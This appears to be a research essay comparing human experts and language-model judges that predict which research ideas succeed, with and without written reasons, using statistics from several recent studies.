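In general, if a is the share of good ideas that pass and b the share of bad ones, then

odds that an idea is good after passing = odds before × a / b

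Fluency moves a and b towards 1, and their ratio with them. The table adds two other cases.

| Case | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Good among those that pass | Good among those rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary writers | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Fluent rationalizers | 99% | 95% | 31% | 8% |
| Readers who check the claims | 90% | 30% | 56% | 6% |
| Good ideas that are hard to explain | 50% | 60% | 26% | 35% |

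The last column shows that a failure can be informative even when a pass isn't. An idea is probably bad if a fluent writer can't make a case for it, but this happens to fewer than four ideas in 100, so it doesn't save the laboratory much.

A less fluent writer can also get bad ideas approved by trying repeatedly. Suppose each attempt to justify an idea has an independent 90% chance of convincing the reader if the idea is good and a 60% chance if it is bad. With three attempts, 99.9% of the good ideas and 93.6% of the bad ones will pass, and the chance that a passing idea is good falls back to 31%. A language model can write dozens of drafts cheaply, so a filter that worked fairly well when people wrote their own proposals may stop working even if the rules stay the same.

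As the third row shows, readers can lower the share of bad ideas that pass by checking whether the claims are true instead of whether the case is persuasive. The reasons still don't need to be faithful, as long as they can be checked and bear on success.

The last row is the worst case for requiring reasons. The rejected ideas are better on average than the ones that pass, so choosing at random would work better than the filter. This could happen with unusual projects whose merits depend on something the judge can't put into words.

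### What invented reasons can cost

An invented reason can make a judge too confident, because she may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the laboratory head's instinct picks the better of two projects 70% of the time. After choosing by instinct, she should be 70% sure, or odds of 7 to 3. If she then treats her invented reason as separate evidence of the same strength, the odds become 49 to 9 and she feels 84% sure, though she is still right only 70% of the time. Under Cushman's theory, a belief she extracts from one choice can help with the next, but it can't support the choice it came from.

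Readers can make a similar mistake. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought. They found that 21.7% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the chain of thought shows how the model really reached its answer. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Explaining a past choice can also make people more attached to it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in earlier studies came to like a swapped-in option more within seconds of explaining why they had "chosen" it. But the effect has limits. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces and then justify some of their ratings, three of which the researchers had altered.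 Participants missed the change about 41% of the time. When they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall their own, they gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

So people can defend a view they never held and still return to their own when they have a reason to doubt the record. A laboratory head who has defended a project for a year is in a harder position. She has also spent money on it, and the research on accountability found that having to answer for a decision already made tends to entrench it. Her laboratory could make it easier for her to change her mind by recording how sure she was before she wrote any reasons.

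An unfaithful rationale can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. Barez and colleagues imagine a driverless car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies them as a road sign. If the car's written explanation is that there are no obstacles ahead, engineers may look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification. Something similar happens if the laboratory head turns down PU-Net because she is tired of point clouds, but writes that the team lacks an engineer. The team spends six months hiring one and applies again, and she rejects the project for a different stated reason.

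The team could have avoided this by first testing her reason, the way researchers test a model's. A colleague could show her similar proposals, some from teams with an engineer and some without, and see whether her verdicts change. If they don't, hiring an engineer won't help. The test is easier to run on an outcome-trained judge, because a developer can change one detail of a proposal and ask the model again in a fresh session, where its earlier answer can't influence the new one.

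## Predicting which research succeeds, with and without stated reasons

Changing one detail of a proposal can show whether a judge's stated reasons affect its verdicts, but checking whether the verdicts are good requires comparing them with what happened to the research. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) made this comparison for language models that read a short research pitch and predict the prestige of the journal that published the research. Four of the studies already discussed made similar comparisons.

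| Study | What the judge predicts | Where the correct answer comes from | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI methods works better | Number of benchmarks won | 1,585 pairs |
| Gong and colleagues | Which of four tiers a pitch belongs to | Tier of the journal that published it | 120 pitches in management, 200 in each of seven other fields |
| Mule and colleagues | Which of two methods does better on one benchmark | Public leaderboards | 869 familiar pairs, 705 from other fields, 1,750 from Wen's study |
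| Tong and colleagues | Which of two papers has more citations | Citations so far | 1,000 pairs |
| Baig and colleagues | Which of two AI safety proposals is better | Preferences of experienced researchers | 92 pairs |

The first three papers trained models both with and without written reasoning, so they come closest to testing whether a judge does better when it has to give reasons. But in each paper, the two kinds of model also differed in other ways.

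### Imitating a model's own reasoning

Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older methods and tested it on pairs that included at least one newer method. Before training, it gave the right verdict whichever method came first on 51.4% of the pairs. After training on labels alone, it did so on 77.0%. They also trained a version to reason, using an approach similar to STaR. For each training pair, they used one of GPT-4.1's own chains of thought that had reached the right verdict. This version scored 48.0% when they picked among those chains at random and 47.8% when a language model picked.

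Inconsistent answers alone can't explain this gap. A judge gets no credit for a pair if its answer changes when the two ideas are swapped, which can lower its score. But even if all of the reasoning version's failures were of this kind, it would have been right on half of those individual questions and 74% of questions overall. The label-only version was right on at least 77%.

Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was poor to begin with, because GPT-4.1 was close to guessing. Removing the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts doesn't fix this. Suppose a model can work out the answer for 20% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on about 60% of all pairs, and two thirds of the reasoning that remains will have reached the right verdict by luck.

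Imitation probably also teaches the model very little about the verdict. Training penalizes errors on every token of the chain of thought, and the verdict is only one of perhaps several hundred. The text before the verdict has usually argued for one of the two ideas, so the model can predict the verdict from that argument without learning anything about research.

Mule and colleagues had the same trouble with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. They trained it to imitate GPT-5's reasoning on 1,369 pairs, keeping only reasoning that ended in the right verdict, and its score stayed at about 25%. Imitating 170 explanations from research papers raised the score to 37.5%. But when they then rewarded the model for correct verdicts, it reached about 70% after either kind of imitation. So Wen's result is good evidence against training a judge to copy weak reasoning, but much weaker evidence against having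 it reason at all.

The label-only judge also seems to have learned more than accidental features of its training pairs. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, the judge's accuracy barely changed. It scored 63.6% on the unpublished projects, whose results had never been on the internet. But the same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so much of what the judge used must already have been in GPT-4.1.

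### How the experts did

Wen and colleagues compared the trained model with human experts on 45 of the harder pairs, all about language models. Five researchers who knew the topic judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model, which could also search for related papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts' score rose to 27 when Wen and colleagues counted only the researcher who turned out to be most accurate on each topic.

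With so few pairs, a gap of seven could be due to chance. It's clearer that the experts had little basis for their judgments. On average, a researcher agreed with the majority of her group, herself included, 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins.

The experts all wrote rationales, but they may have done so after deciding. If so, the study provides little evidence about experts who work through their reasons before choosing.

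Gong and colleagues recruited 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals. Each read eight pitches, assigned each to a tier, and rated their confidence and knowledge of the topic. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where it produced a winner. A panel of 174 doctoral students and postdocs did almost as well, with 40.8% on 103 pitches. Neither seniority nor confidence predicted who was right.

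The four models that Gong and colleagues trained on labels scored between 55.0% and 59.2% on all 120 pitches. On the 89 pitches, the experts' majority, a pair of trained models, or both were right 77.5% of the time, so someone who always knew which to believe would do much better than either. Reading the experts' reasons might help with that choice, but the study didn't test this.

### Reasoning about journal tiers

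Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a judge that reasons. It scored 40.3% in management, about 15 points below the weakest label-only model. With 120 pitches, the standard error on each score is about 4.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They take the result as a sign that this kind of judgment is tacit and is learned more reliably from examples than from arguments, and they cite Wilson and Schooler's work on jam and college courses in support.

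The training also differed in several other ways. The reasoning judges started from partly different models, and their training rewarded different answers. A label-only model learned to give the correct tier as high a probability as possible, while a reasoning model received a reward of 1 for the correct tier and 0.3 for a neighbouring one. For example, a model might give a pitch a 40% chance of belonging to the top tier, 35% to the second, 20% to the third and 5% to the bottom. The top tier is the best guess if only exact answers count, as they did in the test. But choosing it gives an average reward of 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.505, while choosing the second tier gives 0.35 + 0.3 × (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.53. The reward therefore taught the model to avoid the top and bottom tiers, where half of the test pitches belonged.

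For questions it rarely got right, the model also received hints during training based on the correct tier, but it had no hints during the test. Peng and colleagues found that models that learn from reasoning written with knowledge of the answer can do worse when they have to find the answer themselves, and something similar may have happened here.

Gong and colleagues report that the reasoning judge was nearly as accurate as the label-only models when its written argument supported the same tier as its final answer, and far less accurate when it didn't. This might mean that sound reasoning would do as well as no reasoning, or just that arguments and answers agree more often on easy pitches.

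Without any training on research outcomes, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% across all 1,520 pitches in eight fields when it reasoned at length and 32.3% when it answered directly. Reasoning didn't help, but both scores are so close to guessing that there was little skill for it to improve or damage. In management, GPT-5.5 with reasoning never used the top or bottom tier, so it couldn't have scored above 50%.

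Much of the difficulty in naming tiers is knowing where a field draws the lines between them. Untrained GPT-4.1 was close to guessing when it had to name the tier, yet it picked the better-published of two management pitches 76.0% of the time. Label-only training raised this to 84.3%, and GPT-5.2, which reasons before answering, scored 78.7% without any training. The label-only models' lead shrank from more than 20 points on naming tiers to 6 to 8 points on comparing two ideas. A laboratory head choosing between PU-Net and Open3D needs to know which is better, and the exact tier doesn't matter much.

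### Familiar benchmarks and new fields

If giving reasons works as a regularizer, judges that give them should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar cases. Mule and colleagues provide the best data on this, because they tested the same trained models on three sets of pairs. The first set was familiar, drawn from the same language benchmarks as the training data. The second came from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, and the third was Wen's test set. All the trained judges in the table started as Qwen3-8B, and the scores are the percentages of pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

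| Judge | Familiar | Other fields | Wen's pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-only | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Reward, coherent reasons, first lessons from papers | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Reward, coherent reasons, first lessons from GPT-5 | 68.9 | 41.1 | 56.5 |
| Reward, reasons that became superficial | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| Reward, no coherent reasons | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |

The label-only judge beat the judge whose reasons became superficial by almost 6 points on familiar pairs, but lost to it by 3 points on other fields and 4 points on Wen's pairs. This makes it plausible that writing reasons acted as regularization, keeping the model from learning incidental patterns in the familiar benchmarks.

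But this judge's reasons got shorter and worse as training went on. By the end, it was justifying choices by saying, for example, that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It's hard to see how such a remark could have improved its judgment of molecular models. The two judges that kept writing coherent reasons did worse than label-only training on Wen's pairs, and only one of them did better on other fields.

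The judge in the last row of the table is the closest to a control. Mule and colleagues trained it with the same reward method as the two coherent judges, but gave it no examples of reasoning first. In one version it learned to skip the reasoning, and after they penalised short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The judge that learned coherent reasons from papers scored about 1 point lower than this one on familiar pairs, 2 points higher on other fields and 4 points lower on Wen's pairs. The first two differences are small enough to be chance, and the third goes against the idea that reasons help a judge generalize.

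So something other than the content of their reasons probably helped the reward-trained judges on Wen's pairs, perhaps the training method. Label-only training used a learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the model) forty times as large as reward training did, and smaller steps can themselves limit overfitting. Mule and colleagues also seem to have trained each judge only once, and another run might have scored a few points higher or lower.

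Reward training appears to have made two of the judges favour long descriptions. The judge with coherent reasons from papers was about 13 points more accurate when the winning idea had the longer description. The gap was 12 points for the judge without coherent reasons, so the bias can't have come from writing good arguments. The label-only judge's gap was under 3 points and could be due to chance, but this judge favoured newer ideas more than any of the others did. That may be reasonable, since newer methods usually win on these benchmarks.

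### Being right and being consistent

The label-only judge's lead on familiar pairs also depends on how one counts. When a judge picks the same idea in both orders, it is either right twice or wrong twice. When it contradicts itself, it is right once and wrong once, but gets no credit. Adding back half of the contradictory pairs therefore gives its accuracy on individual questions, as long as it always gave a valid answer. Mule and colleagues report enough to do this for the familiar pairs:

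| Judge | Right in both orders | Consistent | Right on individual questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-only | 77.1% | 94.4% | 79.9% |
| Reward, coherent reasons from papers | 71.4% | 88.1% | 77.3% |
| Reward, no coherent reasons | 72.7% | 87.6% | 78.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, direct answer | 20.1% | 29.1% | 55.6% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 25.3% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, direct answer | 30.0% | 51.9% | 54.1% |
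| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 27.4% | 41.9% | 56.4% |

On individual questions, the label-only judge's lead over the judge with coherent reasons falls from almost 6 points to less than 3. The judge that gives reasons is nearly as good at predicting which idea will win, but it contradicts itself about twice as often.

The figures for untrained models change even more. Mule and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped Qwen3-8B by about 5 points and hurt Llama. On individual questions, however, reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B and slightly improved Llama. It mainly changed the strength of each model's bias toward the idea presented first or second.

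Consistency does matter, because a laboratory wouldn't want its choice to depend on the order of two files. But a laboratory could easily improve consistency by putting each question to the judge several times in both orders and taking the majority answer. This would remove some of the random variation that comes from writing a different argument each time. A fair comparison should probably let both kinds of judge do this.

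### A judge that always reasons

Tong and colleagues trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, using 720,341 pairs of papers, about 68 times as many as Mule and colleagues had. Their best judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 (81.6%), which had no such training.

It also did well on later papers. On 904 pairs from 2025, after its training data ended, it scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. On the 194 pairs from the last four months of 2025, which appeared after the base model's release, training raised the score from 69.6% to 81.4%. This gain can't come from remembering how people received the papers, which is a risk with citations and seemed to happen when the judge assessed Open3D.

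Transfer between fields was weaker. A version trained only on computer science papers improved by 6.5 points in physics, while the version also trained on physics papers improved by 16.8. In mathematics, the gains were 3.4 and 9.8 points. None of the training data included biology, and on 160 pairs of biology papers the fully trained judge's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, or nine more correct pairs.

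These results don't show that reasoning caused the gains. Tong and colleagues compare their judges with the same models before training and with other companies' models, but not with a label-only version. The untrained models also had to write out their reasoning, so the gains over them measure the effect of learning from citations. A label-only judge trained on the same 720,341 pairs might have scored higher or lower.

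Label-only judges can transfer to other fields too. Gong and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on management and tested it on seven other social sciences, where it averaged 37.9%, compared with 55.0% in management and 25% for guessing. A much smaller model fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. They didn't report how their reasoning judge did outside management, where reasons would be most likely to help if they act as a regularizer.

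### More reasoning without more training

A laboratory that uses an ordinary language model as its judge can often choose how long the model reasons, though not how the developer trained it. In Mule and colleagues' tests, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from low to high improved its score slightly, from 57.7% to 61.1% on familiar pairs and from 42.8% to 46.0% in other fields.

Baig and colleagues found a larger gain for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its score on TASTE rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to rate one proposal at a time. No other model they tested improved in both formats.

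This result should be treated with caution. A 12-point difference on 92 pairs is 11 pairs. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose scores ranged from 41% to 60%. If all 19 had guessed independently, the highest score would typically have been about 60% and the lowest about 40%. Fable 5's gain in both formats suggests more than luck, but both formats used the same proposals and expert labels. Extra reasoning also generally helped less when the researchers asked models for their own preferences instead of a prediction of the experts' preferences. Fable 5 could also reason at its low setting, so the test only compares more reasoning with less.

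Telling the models what to look for made about as much difference for some of them. When Baig and colleagues gave the models the human experts' scoring guide, Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%. Most other models also improved. This fits the older studies of simple formulas, where experts contributed most by knowing which features to consider.

Written reasons also helped researchers find a mistake in how the models made predictions. Baig and colleagues asked for about 100 words of justification and noticed that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite the guide's instruction not to focus on that. This consideration seemed to drive 42% of the predictions where both proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs,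 which confirmed that the mistake was real. The sample is tiny, but nobody could have got the same hint from the verdicts alone.

### What the correct answers reward

A judge can learn only what its labels measure, and some of these labels may favour judges that don't reason. A journal's tier depends partly on style and fashion, so a label-only judge may be able to predict it from a paper's title or choice of theory without considering whether the idea is good. In one of Gong and colleagues' tests, shortening the pitches to two or three sentences lowered a small label-only model's score from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it must have relied heavily on details of the ideas' presentation. The larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%.

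Standards also change over time. A label-only judge trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on papers from 2025 onwards, while one trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The judge trained on older papers put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier because standards had risen. If it had given reasons, someone might have noticed that it was rewarding qualities that had become ordinary, though a simple count of its verdicts would also have revealed the problem.

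Benchmark results are closer to what people usually mean by an idea working, and the studies by Wen, Mule and their colleagues use them as labels. Even these labels have a bias, because Wen and colleagues took both ideas in a pair from the results of a single paper, whose authors usually want their own method to win and may have spent more effort on it. A judge could do well by recognising which idea the authors favoured, without assessing the merits of either.

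A model that gives only verdicts can still indicate how confident it is. Gong and colleagues took the 10% of pitches on which each label-only model was most confident and found that the model was right on 94.6% of them, averaged over eight fields and three models. The human experts' confidence did not predict whether they were right. A laboratory could act on the models' confident verdicts and have people look closely at the rest, which would save more time than asking for a rationale every time. But this accuracy was measured on the kind of pitches the models had trained on, so it is not a basis for expecting the same reliability on a project unlike anything in the records.

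### Varying only the rationale

A cleaner experiment would give two copies of one model the same pairs, the same reward and the same number of training steps. One copy would answer immediately, and the other would write its reasons first. A third copy could write the same amount of meaningless text, to show whether any benefit came from the reasons or from the extra computation. Each copy would need several training runs and a test in fields it hadn't seen.

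The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose exactly one of two judges is right on 20% of the pairs. With 900 test pairs, the standard error on the difference between their scores would be about 1.5 percentage points, so a true difference of 3 points would usually be visible. Mule's and Wen's test sets are about that size or larger.

An experiment with people would take more work. Half the experts would write reasons before choosing, and the other half would only choose. To detect a difference of 5 points when accuracy is near 50%, each half would have to make about 800 independent judgments, while Wen and colleagues collected 222 in total. At nine minutes per judgment, the group that writes reasons would need 120 hours, only slightly more than one researcher took, on average, to carry out one of the unpublished ideas.
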